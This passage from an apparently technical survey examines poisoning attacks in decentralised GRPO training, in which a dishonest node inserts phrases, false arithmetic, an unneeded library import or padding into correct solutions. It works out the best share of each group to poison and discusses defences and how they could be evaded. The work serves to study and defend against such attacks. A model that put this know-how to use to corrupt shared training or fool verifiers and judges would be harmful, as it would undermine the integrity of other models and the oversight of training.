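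A homogeneous network also has a drawback, because every participant needs the weights of the model being trained. An attacker who joins can therefore test attacks on a copy of the model, which an annotator or dataset publisher would not normally have.

### What a dishonest node can do

In Blagoev and colleagues' threat model, a dishonest node controls its own completions and, in vertical training, its choice of prompts. It cannot change another node's weights, reward function or training code, so it can influence other models only if they train on what it sends.

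In this threat model, the attacker can send only text, but the text doesn't have to come from a model. The attacker can take a correct solution from a public dataset and edit it by hand.

Real systems can give a node more power. A SAPO node also broadcasts the reference answers to its questions, so it could mislead the other nodes with false ones unless they work out the answers themselves. INTELLECT-2 contributors reported their own rewards, and the check that Jaghouar and colleagues describe only requires each reward to lie within a permitted range. A contributor that ran the right model on the right prompt could therefore have marked a wrong answer as correct without failing that check. In grail, by contrast, validators recalculate a sample of the rewards.

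The dishonest node has access to the reward rule, since every node scores completions itself. It usually also has the final answers for mathematics problems and the tests for programming problems. Blagoev and colleagues also assume that the node can get full worked solutions, which many public datasets include.

An organiser could withhold the answers and the reward function from the nodes, but the attacker can still generate several solutions to a problem and treat the most common answer as correct. This works best on problems the model can already solve. On very hard problems, the most common answer may be wrong, and a poisoned completion that uses it would receive no reward.

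The attacker wants honest models to pick up an unwanted behaviour while their rewards stay high. The attacker's completions must also earn high rewards, since GRPO makes low-scoring completions less likely. Blagoev and colleagues test four unwanted behaviours, from a meaningless phrase to code that imports a library the attacker could control.

Templar Research caught miners cheating in grail's early deployment, probably just to earn more tokens for less work. Some miners generated text with a smaller model and used the correct one only to produce the proof. Others altered the first few words of a completion to give away the answer. Completions then became much shorter, because a model that already has the answer doesn't need to reason. Training on these completions would have taught the model to skip its reasoning, even if the miners didn't mean to poison it.

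The attacker's budget is its share of the completions. Most of the experiments by Blagoev and colleagues use one dishonest node out of four, which they treat as equivalent to two colluding nodes out of eight because both supply 25% of the completions. One person can register several nodes, so in an open network the budget depends on how many completions an attacker can get accepted, rather than on how many people are dishonest.

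## How poisoned completions spread through decentralised GRPO

A dishonest node can teach other nodes' models to write almost anything that the reward function does not check. Blagoev and colleagues demonstrated this in November 2025 and published a peer-reviewed version in the Findings of ACL in July 2026. The dishonest node takes a correct solution, adds the unwanted text and shares the result. Because the final answer is right, the honest nodes give the completion full reward and train on all of it.

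The attack works because GRPO gives every token of a completion the same credit and each node trains on the text it receives as if its own model had written it.

### Why unwanted words get credit

Most of the attacks target models learning to solve GSM8K, a public collection of school mathematics problems. The model writes its reasoning in one field and its final answer in another. It earns a reward of 1 if the correct answer appears in the answer field and 0 otherwise, so "54 cows" passes when the reference answer is 54. Nothing checks the reasoning, so an attacker can put a phrase there without losing reward.

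*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) independently proves that equal credit for every token follows from rewarding only the outcome. Neither the reward still to come nor the group average that GRPO subtracts from it changes with position in the text.

In ordinary training, equal credit does little harm. A model's irrelevant habits appear about as often in its wrong completions as in its right ones, so GRPO strengthens them in some completions and weakens them in others. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats the credit a token receives because of other tokens as noise. Such noise can slow learning, but on average it does not push the model towards any particular habit.

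The attacker puts the phrase only in completions with the right answer, so its effect does not average out. GRPO makes the phrase more likely whenever the group also contains a wrong completion. Early in training, when honest participants' models often fail, the phrase may be the most consistent difference between the right and wrong completions in a group.

Scoring individual steps would not necessarily solve the problem. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) describes a dense reward as a term added to the completion's advantage at each token. The term is positive for steps that seem to raise the chance of success and negative for steps that seem to lower it. An irrelevant phrase does neither, so its term would be close to zero and the phrase would keep the completion's advantage. If that advantage were 1.73, the term would have to be below −1.73 before GRPO discouraged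 the phrase.

### Why the honest model need not write the phrase first

Reinforcement learning protected models from some of the attacks in earlier sections because a reward can only strengthen what the model already writes. If an honest model writes a phrase once in 1,000 completions, only about 1% of groups of 12 completions would contain it, so GRPO could rarely reward it. But in decentralised GRPO, a dishonest node can put the phrase into every group it contributes to, even if no honest model would ever write it.

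The loss function treats these inserted words like any others. For each token $a_t$, Blagoev and colleagues multiply the advantage by the ratio of two probabilities, both computed with the receiving node's own model. The ratio equals 1 at the moment of the update, and it gives the gradient

$$A_i \,\nabla \log \pi(a_t)$$

where $\pi(a_t)$ is the probability that the receiving model gives the token. This is the right gradient if the receiving model wrote the completion. If some other writer produced the token with probability $\mu(a_t)$, the standard correction, called importance sampling, would multiply the gradient by $\pi(a_t)/\mu(a_t)$. An attacker who inserts a word by hand produces it with certainty, so $\mu$ is 1. If the honest model gives that word a probability of 0.0001, the corrected gradient would be 10,000 times smaller.

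A node can't easily make this correction, because it doesn't know how the sender produced the text, and a dishonest sender could report false probabilities. LlamaRL, for example, uses importance sampling to correct for a milder version of the problem, where its generators may have slightly older weights than its trainer.

Without a correction, surprising words have more influence than expected ones. When training raises a token's probability, it pushes up the model's internal score for that token in proportion to $1-\pi(a_t)$. This factor is 0.05 for a word the model expects with 95% probability, and almost 1, or about 20 times as large, for the first word of an unfamiliar phrase. An unfamiliar phrase can therefore account for much of what the model learns from a completion, even if it makes up only a small part of the text.

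In effect, the attacker turns part of the reinforcement learning into supervised fine-tuning on text the attacker chooses. Supervised fine-tuning multiplies each token's gradient by 1, while GRPO multiplies it by the advantage, which can be larger. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) showed that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards amounts to a contrast between samples and raises the model's success rate. That analysis assumes that an earlier version of the same model wrote all the samples. The attack breaks this assumption but leaves the rewards correct, so the honest models can still get better at mathematics as they learn the phrase.

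### How much of a group to poison

The more completions an attacker poisons in a group, the less each one stands out and the smaller the advantage GRPO gives it. The following calculation finds the best compromise between the number of poisoned completions and the advantage each receives. It simplifies the analysis by Blagoev and colleagues, with every reward either 0 or 1.

Let $p$ be the share of a group that is poisoned, and suppose that all the poisoned completions are correct and all the others fail. The mean reward is then $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Each poisoned completion has the advantage

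$$A = \frac{1-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

*Goldilocks RL* (2026) uses the same standardised reward for ordinary training, with $p$ as the model's own success rate on a prompt. Multiplying the advantage by the share of poisoned completions gives their total weight in the group:

$$W = pA = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

The weight reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the group is poisoned, and is still 0.4 when a fifth is. In a group of 12, a single poisoned completion has an advantage of 3.3. Three poisoned completions have advantages of 1.73 each, or 5.2 together, and six have 1 each, or 6 together, so the attacker gains little by going from three to six.

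In horizontal training, some of the honest nodes' completions in the group will also be correct. If honest completions are right with probability $h$, the mean reward becomes $m = p + (1-p)h$, and the total weight of the poison becomes

$$W = p\sqrt{\frac{1-m}{m}}$$

The table gives the weight for four shares of poison. The last two columns use the expected mean reward, so they ignore chance differences between groups.

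| Poisoned share of group | All honest completions wrong | 40% of honest completions right | 80% of honest completions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 12 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 1 in 5 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| 1 in 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

When a quarter of the group is poisoned, the weight on the poisoned completions falls by about three quarters as the honest nodes' success rate rises from zero to 80%. A horizontal attacker therefore has to teach the phrase before the honest models become good at the task, while a vertical attacker can keep the rest of the group wrong throughout training.

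Blagoev and colleagues reach similar conclusions, but they model the honest rewards as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25. With a quarter of the group poisoned, this gives a weight of about 0.33 at an average honest reward of 0.4, compared with 0.23 in the table, and about 0.16 at an average of 0.8, compared with 0.11. Their experiments used rewards of 0 or 1, so the bell curve probably overstates the strength of the horizontal attack later in training.

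Dividing by the standard deviation also helps attackers who poison only a few completions. The Allen Institute for AI omits this division. Without it, the weight would be $p(1-p)$ when the honest completions fail, where $p$ is the poisoned share of the group. One poisoned completion in a group of 12 would then have about 31% of the weight that six would have, compared with 55% under standard GRPO. Poisoning half the group would still give the attacker the most weight.

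The weight also helps explain why the honest models keep the phrase once they have learned it. Suppose they write it with probability $q$ and it does not affect whether they get the right answer. Some of their own wrong completions then contain the phrase, and training on those with GRPO makes the phrase less likely. But because the advantages in a group add up to zero, the average push towards the phrase is $W(1-q)$. This push is strongest when no honest model uses the phrase and fades as they adopt it, but it never becomes negative.

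When every completion contains the phrase, GRPO has no completion without it to compare against, so it stops reinforcing the phrase. If the attacker left at that point, the rewards would not favour dropping the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues observed that honest nodes start passing it on in their own completions before then.

### Four attacks on small models

Blagoev and colleagues ran the main experiments on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, using five random seeds. As in the earlier example, one of the four nodes was dishonest and supplied 96 of the 384 completions in each training iteration. Every honest node trained on the full batch.

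The attack success rate (ASR) in the table is the share of honest models' completions that show the unwanted behaviour, except for the last attack, which targets completion length.

| Attack | What the dishonest node adds | Result in honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | A fixed phrase that has nothing to do with the problem | ASR near 100% within 40 iterations |
| False equation | A step in which 2 and 2 make 5 | ASR of about 90% |
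| Code library | A call to an unnecessary library | ASR over 50% |
| Needless length | Correct but long-winded text | Completions more than twice as long |

The paper calls the phrase an "out-of-context" attack because it is unrelated to the task. It calls the equation and the library "in-context" attacks because they alter the mathematics or the code itself. These terms do not refer to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt.

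Inserting a fixed phrase is the easiest attack to carry out, since the same words fit into any solution. In the first 15 iterations or so, honest models often wrote the phrase with a word or two wrong, which did not count as a success. The attack used many examples, with the dishonest node contributing 3,840 completions over 40 iterations. Blagoev and colleagues also tried inserting three nonsense words at the start of every sentence, and counted a success only if an honest model did the same throughout its solution. They use this extreme case to argue that an attacker can insert practically any text.

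The false-equation attack used vertical training because few GSM8K problems involve adding or multiplying 2 and 2. The dishonest node used genuine GSM8K problems, so its prompts would have passed a check that they belonged to the dataset. In each solution, it changed the result of that calculation from 4 to 5 but kept the correct final answer. One altered solution gives the total price of two $2 items as $5, then adds only $4 to the bill.

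For each prompt, the dishonest node wrote half of the completions as poisoned solutions and the other half as random wrong answers. The poisoned solutions got an advantage of 1 and the wrong answers got −1. According to the calculation above, this is the best split, however skilled the honest nodes are.

The ASR for this attack is measured only over completions that add or multiply 2 and 2, so the 90% is not a share of all solutions. Only the answer 5 counts as a success. Early in training, some honest models wrote that 2 and 2 make 3, and the paper counts these completions as failures even though the attack had already disturbed the models' arithmetic.

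Honest models sometimes wrote the false equation and then continued with the correct value, as the poisoned solutions do. In other cases, the error carried through and changed the final answer. The verifier gives those completions no reward, which indirectly discourages letting the error affect the answer. It cannot discourage writing the error and then ignoring it, and a model that has learned to do this would look normal to anyone who checked only its answers. In the first version of the paper, Blagoev and colleagues found no significant effect on performance on other problems.

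In the code library attack, a programming version of the model learned to solve mathematics questions by writing short Python programs. The reward depended only on whether the program printed the right answer. The attacker's programs imported an unneeded library that correctly performed a simple operation such as multiplication. The attack worked in horizontal training because the attacker could add the library to almost any solution.

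An attack counted as successful only if the inserted library call ran successfully, so the ASR of over 50% is a stronger result than it looks beside the others. Blagoev and colleagues point out that the library's owner could add harmful code in a later update, and that the model and its training data would look harmless until then. The update would harm users only if the library were installed on their machines, which is more likely if an AI agent installs whatever its programs require.

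**Needless length.** The last attack makes honest nodes' models write longer solutions without adding false or irrelevant claims. Longer completions slow training and make the finished model more expensive to run. Wang and colleagues also tried to lengthen answers, by flipping preference labels, but the answers grew by only about a third. The models and tasks differ, but the larger increase here fits the attacker's greater power, since a dishonest node can write long answers itself instead of choosing between existing ones.

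The loss divides each completion's contribution by its length, so each token of a long correct solution gets less weight than each token of a short one. This did not stop the attack. A likely reason is that the long solutions continue past the points where a model would normally stop, and the model learns to keep writing at each of these points.

### Fewer dishonest nodes, or no answer key

A quarter of all completions is a large share compared with the 0.5% to 5% of preference pairs poisoned by Rando and Tramèr, among others. When Blagoev and colleagues reduced the share of dishonest nodes, the vertical attacks still worked but the horizontal ones failed. In an earlier test of the inserted phrase in horizontal training, the attack had very little success with one poisoned completion in each group of 12, but succeeded with three or six.

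This is partly because a smaller share weakens the two kinds of attack differently. A horizontal attacker with a twelfth of the completions has one place in every group, and its influence fades quickly as the honest models improve, as the table of weights shows. A vertical attacker with the same share writes a twelfth of the groups and can still poison half of each, where the poison has a weight of 0.5 throughout training. The honest nodes' groups do not counteract this, because a phrase unrelated to success gets no consistent credit or blame in them.

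However, the calculation does not fully account for the results. Averaged over all the groups, the vertical attacker's weight is only about 0.04. The horizontal attacker's weight starts at 0.28 and falls to 0.04 only when honest completions are right about 80% of the time. On this measure, the horizontal attack should do better early on. The optimiser may explain some of the difference, since it rescales updates according to their recent size. Concentration may matter too, because a few heavily poisoned groups in a batch could affect the model differently from a little poison in every group.

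The vertical result is more worrying for the organiser of a large open network, because such a network would probably have to use vertical training. INTELLECT-2's rule for assigning prompts to contributors would make it harder to plant the false equation, but not the inserted phrase, because the phrase fits any prompt.

If the organiser kept the reference answers secret, the attacker would have to guess them, for instance by taking the most common answer among several attempts. In vertical training, a wrong guess does the attacker little harm, because all 12 completions then earn 0 and the honest models learn nothing from the group.

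In horizontal training, a wrong guess can set the attack back. If a quarter of the group is poisoned and honest completions are right 40% of the time, a correct guess gives the poison a weight of about 0.23. A wrong guess gives it about −0.16, so GRPO would discourage the phrase. To make progress on average, the attacker would have to guess right more than about 42% of the time. If honest completions are right 80% of the time, that threshold rises to about 75%.

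These thresholds assume that the honest nodes do equally well whether or not the attacker guesses right. In practice, the attacker will mostly guess wrong on hard problems, where the honest nodes often fail too. The penalty for a wrong guess is then smaller, and there is none if the whole group fails. Secret answers would therefore slow an attacker most on problems that the honest models can solve and the attacker's model cannot.

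### What the experiments leave open

Most of the models have 1.5 billion parameters and the largest have 3 billion, whereas INTELLECT-2 has 32 billion. Other poisoning studies give mixed evidence on the effect of model size, so they offer little basis for predicting how a larger model would respond, although GRPO assigns credit the same way at any size.

The tasks are also easy by current standards. Harder tasks could help a horizontal attacker, since honest models would fail more often and leave the attacker more time and more weight. But they could also hinder the attacker, since correct solutions would be harder to obtain unless someone had published them.

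Most of the reported success rates come from completions that honest models wrote during training. This matters less for the inserted phrase than it may seem, because most problems were new to the models when they wrote those completions. Forty iterations of 32 prompts cover at most 1,280 of GSM8K's about 7,500 training problems.

The distinction matters more for the false equation, because the attacker trained the honest models on a small set of chosen problems. The first version of the paper includes a test on held-out problems whose solutions should involve 2 and 2. After 20 iterations, honest models gave the false result in more than half of the relevant completions, so they had learned the false equation itself and not just the altered solutions.

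None of the attacks used a secret trigger. A developer would notice the inserted phrase after reading a few of the model's answers. The false equation is harder to find because it appears only when a problem calls for that sum. This makes it more like a backdoor, although any user could set it off by accident. It is still uncertain whether a dishonest node could plant a true backdoor this way. In vertical training, the attacker could add a trigger to its own prompts, but honest nodes' prompts would not contain it. In horizontal training, a single node doesn't control the prompts.

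The honest nodes in these experiments also trained on everything they received. In SAPO, Amico and colleagues let each node filter other nodes' completions before training, but a filter based only on rewards would help little, because poisoned completions receive the maximum reward.

No independent group seems to have replicated the attacks by October 2026, although Blagoev and colleagues have published their code. Sanderson and colleagues accept the result as an exception to their view that GRPO resists poisoning, but did not test it. Mishra and colleagues confirmed the weakness in how GRPO assigns credit, but studied ordinary training with no attacker. The closest later attack, in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (2026), involves nodes that each hold part of a model, so it does not test whether shared completions can spread poison.

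Blagoev and colleagues suggest a subtler attack for future work, based on subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text that shows no sign of it. A dishonest node could share completions that contain no malicious words. They expect such an attack to be virtually impossible to defend against but have not tested whether it would work through GRPO.

Few people may currently be exposed to these attacks. Gensyn stated in an August 2026 copy of its documentation that it was running no official swarms.

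## Defences against poisoned completions

A poisoned completion earns full reward, so a defence must recognise it by something other than its reward, or limit what the model learns from it. Blagoev and colleagues tried several defences against their own attacks. Two of them, checking how likely each token is and having a second language model read each completion, stopped some of the attacks. Other researchers have developed ways to prove which model processed or wrote a text, mostly so that customers can catch companies that secretly run a cheaper model than they advertise.

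### Penalties and reward filters

Blagoev and colleagues tested the KL penalty, which they had left out of their main experiments, as a defence against the phrase attack. It might help because it keeps a model close to its starting point, and the starting model almost never writes the attacker's phrase. In horizontal training, penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.1 both gave little protection, and the penalty made learning worse when there was no attacker.

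The way GRPO usually calculates the penalty suggests why it is so weak. In DeepSeek's original version, the penalty changes the weight on each token's gradient from $A_i$ to

$$A_i - \beta\left(1 - \frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(a_t)}{\pi(a_t)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{start}}(a_t)$ is the probability the starting model gives the token. Once a model has learned a phrase that it used to consider very unlikely, the fraction is close to zero, so the penalty subtracts about $\beta$. A poisoned completion with an advantage of 1.73 then pushes the phrase up with a weight of 1.63 instead. Even when 80% of honest completions are right and a quarter of the group is poisoned, the advantage is about 0.42, still well above the penalty. If Blagoev and colleagues used the same formula, a penalty strong enough to stop the phrase would also have stopped the model from learning much mathematics.

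Another simple defence is to discard completions whose rewards are unusual for their group, an idea borrowed from training systems in which nodes exchange gradients. Blagoev and colleagues reject it without testing it, arguing that a weak model learns from exactly those completions. If an honest completion is the only correct one in a group of 12, its reward is the outlier and its advantage is 3.3. If it is discarded, the model learns nothing from the 11 failures that remain.

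The filter would also miss much of the poison. Late in training, most honest completions are correct, so a poisoned completion has the same reward as most others in its group. In vertical training, the attacker writes the whole group and can give half the completions full reward and the other half none, so the filter has no outlier to remove.

### Checking how likely each token is

In a homogeneous network, a node can use its own copy of the model to check completions from other nodes. It passes each completion through the model once, which gives the probability of every token given the text before it. This is much faster than generating the completion, because the model can process all the tokens in parallel.

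The honest nodes in these experiments picked each token from the model's 50 most likely options. Blagoev and colleagues therefore rejected any completion with even one token outside the top 50. This stopped the inserted phrase and the code library, because both contained tokens that were not in the top 50 at those points.

The check did not stop the false equation. A number is the likely continuation after "2 + 2 =", and there are only ten digits, so 5 is very likely to be among the top 50 even if its probability is tiny. An earlier post by Blagoev and colleagues reported that the check detected about 20% of equation attacks. Removing one poisoned completion in five makes little difference when the attacker fills half of each group, because the total weight of the poison, by the formula in the previous section, falls only from 0.5 to about 0.497.

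Needlessly long completions also pass, for a different reason. The attacker asks the model being trained for 80 completions per question and submits the longest of those with the highest reward. The model generated every token, and the text shows no trace of the attacker's dishonest selection.

The check depends on all nodes using the same weights and the same sampling rule. Suppose honest nodes sampled from the whole vocabulary and each token had a 0.1% chance of falling outside the top 50. The check would then reject about 18% of honest 200-token completions, because they would contain at least one such token. If participants use different models, each node would need a copy of every other participant's model, which Blagoev and colleagues consider infeasible.

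An attacker who knows about the check also has the weights, so she can try different wordings and positions for her message until every token is in the top 50. With 50 choices at each step, there are almost $10^{17}$ ways to write ten tokens. She may be unable to insert an exact phrase early on, but she can probably express the same idea another way.

### What TOPLOC proves

INTELLECT-2 used a different check, TOPLOC, to make sure that contributors ran the right model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations. Before a language model picks its next token, its last layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 entries in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After every 32 tokens, the contributor's node records the 128 largest entries and their positions, and compresses them into a 258-byte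 proof.

A validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares the entries. They rarely match exactly, because different graphics processors add numbers in different orders and round differently. Rounding errors mostly affect small entries, so TOPLOC uses only the 128 largest. It accepts the proof if no more than 38 of them differ in their exponent (roughly, their order of magnitude) and the remaining digits are close enough.

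In tests with different processors and software, Ong and colleagues found at most 28 such differences in honest proofs. Adding hidden instructions to the prompt produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. The thresholds separated every case correctly, though small updates to a model's weights would be harder to detect. Jaghouar and colleagues report that making the proofs slowed generation by about 1% and that checking them could be up to 100 times faster than generation.

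A valid fingerprint proves that a certain model has read a certain text, but not that the model wrote it. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, call this a proof of "reconstructability" and point out that a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run the right model over it and submit a perfect fingerprint. A dishonest node could therefore insert a phrase into a correct solution, calculate the fingerprint of the edited version and pass the check. Some of grail's miners exploited the same gap to pass off a smaller model's text.

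Jaghouar and colleagues knew about this gap and added two checks on how the tokens were chosen. The first requires a completion to reach the maximum length or end with a stop token that had a probability above 0.1, so that contributors can't save work by stopping early. It doesn't stop an attacker who wants longer text. The second uses the distribution of token probabilities across the completion. When a model samples its own text, most of these probabilities are close to 1, but text from a smaller model produces a second cluster near 0. This check would probably miss an inserted phrase, which adds only a few improbable tokens to a completion of hundreds or thousands.

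### Recomputing a completion exactly

A stronger check stops the attacker from choosing tokens. Language models choose among likely tokens with a random number generator, which always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, or seed. If the network assigns the seed, the model, prompt and seed together determine one completion, and the check can reject any other text.

Karvonen and colleagues describe how to check this without writing the text again. Many systems pick a token by adding random noise to the model's score for each candidate and taking the highest total:

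$$\hat t = \arg\max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the score for token $i$, $g_i$ is the noise that the seed produces and $T$ is the temperature, which sets how much the noise matters. A verifier runs the completion through the model once, adds the same noise the sampler used at each position and checks which token should have been chosen.

Assigning the seed closes the gap that let the false equation through. Suppose the model gives 5 a probability of 0.1% after "2 + 2 =". That may well put 5 in the top 50, in which case the likelihood check accepts it every time. An assigned seed would select 5 only about once in 1,000 times. It also stops an attacker from generating 80 completions and submitting the longest, provided the network assigns the prompts as well. Otherwise she could try many prompts and submit those that happen to get long answers.

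Rounding differences can still cause mismatches in honest completions. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier, which leaves up to four mismatches in a completion of 200 tokens. They therefore measure how far the submitted token's total falls below the highest total. Honest mismatches usually happen when two or three candidates have almost equal totals, whereas an inserted word's total would normally be far below the highest.

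The method is designed to detect a provider that consistently departs from its promised settings, for example by running a compressed version of the model. It does this by combining the scores of many tokens, and averaging over 300 tokens would dilute the evidence of a single false digit. To catch poison, a verifier would have to look at the largest gaps in each completion, and an honest completion with one unusual rounding error might then fail.

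Chong, Ohsaki and Ng (2025), in *Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability*, require an exact match instead. Their validators generate randomly chosen segments of the text again. Rewriting the last 50 tokens of a 792-token answer took 2.59 seconds, compared with 32.13 seconds for the whole answer. If $f$ of $k$ segments contain changes and each of $q$ validators checks $r$ segments, the chance of detection is

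$$P = 1 - \left(\frac{\binom{k-f}{r}}{\binom{k}{r}}\right)^q$$

If an attacker changes two of 20 segments, ten validators who each check two segments have a combined 88% chance of noticing. The false equation would usually change only one segment, which lowers the chance to 65%.

Having each validator rewrite only a few segments saves less computation than it appears to, because ten validators who each rewrite two of 20 segments write as many tokens in total as the original answer contains. One trusted validator could rewrite the entire answer with about the same total computation and catch every change. Running the finished text through the model once would take even less computation and still cover every token.

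Exact matching also failed between two models of Nvidia graphics processor, even though nobody had tampered with the text. Chong and colleagues conclude that every participant must use identical hardware and software, which rules out most open networks of volunteers.

### Making the arithmetic reproducible

Blagoev and colleagues suggest solving the hardware problem with reproducible arithmetic, but did not implement it. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a library for this called RepOps. Computers round after each addition, so $(a+b)+c$ can differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$. RepOps makes every processor add in the same order. In a matrix multiplication, it calculates the entries of the result in parallel but adds the terms within each entry one by one. Honest nodes then get identical results, so any difference proves that somebody departed from the agreed calculation.

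The fixed order slows computation. On large data-centre processors, RepOps increased the time to run a 1-billion-parameter Llama model by 58% and an 8-billion-parameter one by 98%. On an older processor with less memory, it more than tripled the time for the 1-billion-parameter model. The tested version also required 32-bit numbers and a single processor, whereas INTELLECT-2's contributors ran the model with 16-bit numbers. Gensyn, which employs most of the RepOps team, offers REE, a package that combines RepOps with the other software needed to run a model. Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe it as a way to get the same result on different types of graphics processor.

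Verde settles disputes when two participants report different results for the same job. They first compare hashes of their saved work to find the earliest step where they disagree, then compare hashes within that step to find the first operation that differs, such as a matrix multiplication. A referee recalculates only that operation to determine who was wrong. The client gets the correct result if at least one participant is honest, even if all the others collude.

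A network could often check completions without the referee. Any honest node with the same weights can recompute another node's text, and checking a text takes less compute than training on it. Verde is more useful for checking the training itself, since repeating it in full takes a lot of compute. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* explains that TOPLOC can't check training, because small rounding differences grow into large ones as training proceeds.

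If the arithmetic were reproducible and seeds and prompts were assigned, a dishonest node could submit only what an honest node would have written. That would stop all four of Blagoev and colleagues' attacks in a homogeneous network, but it wouldn't show that the text is harmless. If the shared model has already learned the phrase, for example before the network introduced the check, every completion that contains it will pass recomputation.

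### Asking another model to judge

A judge model reads the completion and doesn't need to know who wrote it, so it also works in heterogeneous networks. Blagoev and colleagues used Qwen2.5 14B, a model about nine times the size of those in training. Its instructions tell it to examine every sentence and calculation, write down its criticisms and then answer yes or no. Its verdict multiplies the ordinary reward:

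$$r_i = r_{\text{RLVR}} \times r_{\text{judge}}$$

Both factors are 0 or 1, so a completion needs a correct answer and the judge's approval to earn anything.

The judge completely stopped the inserted phrase and the code library. Blagoev and colleagues had written in an earlier post that they had not managed to use a judge on code. The false equation still spread for about 50 iterations before the honest models unlearned it. The judge did not stop needless length, because the long solutions are correct and it finds nothing false or irrelevant in them.

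The researchers measured the judge's accuracy separately. They showed it 100 completions from each of two attacks, repeating each completion four times, and compared its verdicts with those it gave on good solutions from the GSM8K dataset.

| Judge | Phrase attacks accepted | Equation attacks accepted | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% |
| 14B, no written reasoning | 86% | 19.44% | 95% |
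| 7B | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% |
| 32B | 37% | 1.23% | 96% |

The 14B judge was far better at detecting the phrase when it wrote out its criticisms. Without them, it probably checked the mathematics, found it correct and approved the completion. The 32B judge often failed to flag the phrase as irrelevant even when it wrote out its reasoning, so a larger judge is not necessarily safer. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus more on the task and ignore additions that don't affect it.

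The 14B judge makes few errors on attacks, but it rejects about a quarter of good solutions, so many honest completions get no reward. If all 12 completions in a group are right and the judge rejects three of them, GRPO pushes the model away from those three good solutions with an advantage of −1.73 each. Without the judge, all the advantages would be zero. Random rejections would mainly slow learning, but if the judge tends to reject a particular style, such as terse solutions, the model will learn to avoid that style.

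The equation attack may have taken so long to reverse because of how GRPO uses the judge's verdict. In horizontal training, a rejected completion shares a group with honest ones that earn rewards, so it gets a negative advantage and the model learns to avoid the phrase. The equation attack used vertical training, where the attacker filled the rest of the group with wrong answers. When the judge rejects all the poisoned completions in such a group, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from it. The judge can discourage the false equation only after an honest model writes it in its own group, where other completions earn a reward.

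This doesn't explain why the attack made any progress. At an acceptance rate of 1.54%, the judge would accept a poisoned completion in about 9% of the attacker's groups. The accepted completion has an advantage of 3.3, but the five rejected ones also contain the false equation and have about −0.3 each, so the net push in those groups is about 1.8. Without a judge, six poisoned completions with an advantage of 1 give a push of 6 in every group. Averaged over all the attacker's groups, the push with the judge would be only about 3% as strong. Either the judge accepted poisoned completions more often during training than in the separate test, or the optimiser amplified a weak but consistent signal.

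Judging also takes a lot of computation. In the main experiments, each node writes 96 completions per step and receives 288 more. If it judges all 384 with a 14-billion-parameter model, and each criticism is as long as the solution being judged, the judging takes more than 30 times as much computation as writing the node's own completions. A trusted organiser could judge each completion once for everybody, but many decentralised systems exist to avoid a central organiser.

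Blagoev and colleagues conclude that a 14-billion-parameter judge is sufficient for training models of any size. Their evidence comes from school mathematics and simple programs, which a model of that size handles competently. A judge that can't follow a difficult proof can't detect a false step in it, and the researchers acknowledge that some tasks and languages may have no adequate judge.

### Why a model cannot be its own judge

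A node could avoid running a second large model by using the model it is training to judge incoming completions. Blagoev and colleagues tried this with the false equation, and it failed in every run. At first, the 1.5-billion-parameter models wrote mostly gibberish and rarely produced a readable verdict, and later they answered yes to everything.

They explain the failure by separating writing a solution from accepting or rejecting one. The verifier rewards correct solutions, but nothing rewards the model for correctly accepting or rejecting a solution, because nobody tells it which completions were poisoned. Rejecting a completion with the right answer only loses reward. The model therefore earns the most by accepting all completions, including the poisoned ones, which always have the right answer.

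This explains why training doesn't teach the model to judge well, but not why it came to answer "yes". If no reward depends on the verdict, GRPO doesn't directly make any verdict more likely. The change could be a side effect, since training on solutions alters the same weights that produce the verdicts. A model that has begun to write that 2 and 2 make 5 is also less likely to object when it reads that claim. Using a frozen copy from before training as the judge would avoid both effects, but these models were already poor judges then.

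### Attackers who know about the defence

None of the attacks in these experiments was designed to evade a defence, so the results don't show how well the judge would detect attacks that were. Blagoev and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test such attacks and leave them to future work. They give the example of an attacker who adds text that gets the judge to approve a completion, as a jailbreak gets a model to comply.

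The judge is an open model, so an attacker who knows its instructions can test completions on her own copy and submit only those that pass. The average acceptance rate is a poor guide to how well this would work. A rate of 3.75% means 15 acceptances in 400 verdicts. Because the verdicts are partly random, these could come from 15 completions that each passed once by luck. They could also come from three completions that passed all four times and a fourth that passed three times, in which case an attacker could find the reliable ones and send more like them. An organiser could keep the judge and its instructions secret, but an attacker might still learn which completions it rejects by watching how the other models change.

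Poisoning that makes completions needlessly long requires a separate defence, and Blagoev and colleagues recommend limiting completion length to suit the task. Their experiments already limited the prompt and answer to a combined 1,024 tokens, and raising this to 1,280 or 1,536 did not lengthen the answers much, so a useful limit would have to be much tighter. A tight limit may be acceptable for school mathematics, where solutions are short, but hard problems need answers of very different lengths, and the limit would cut off the longest legitimate reasoning.

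In horizontal training, nodes could compare a completion's length with that of other correct completions for the same prompt. This wouldn't help in vertical training, where the attacker writes all the completions for a prompt and can make every correct one long.

### A judge that reads the reasoning also trains it

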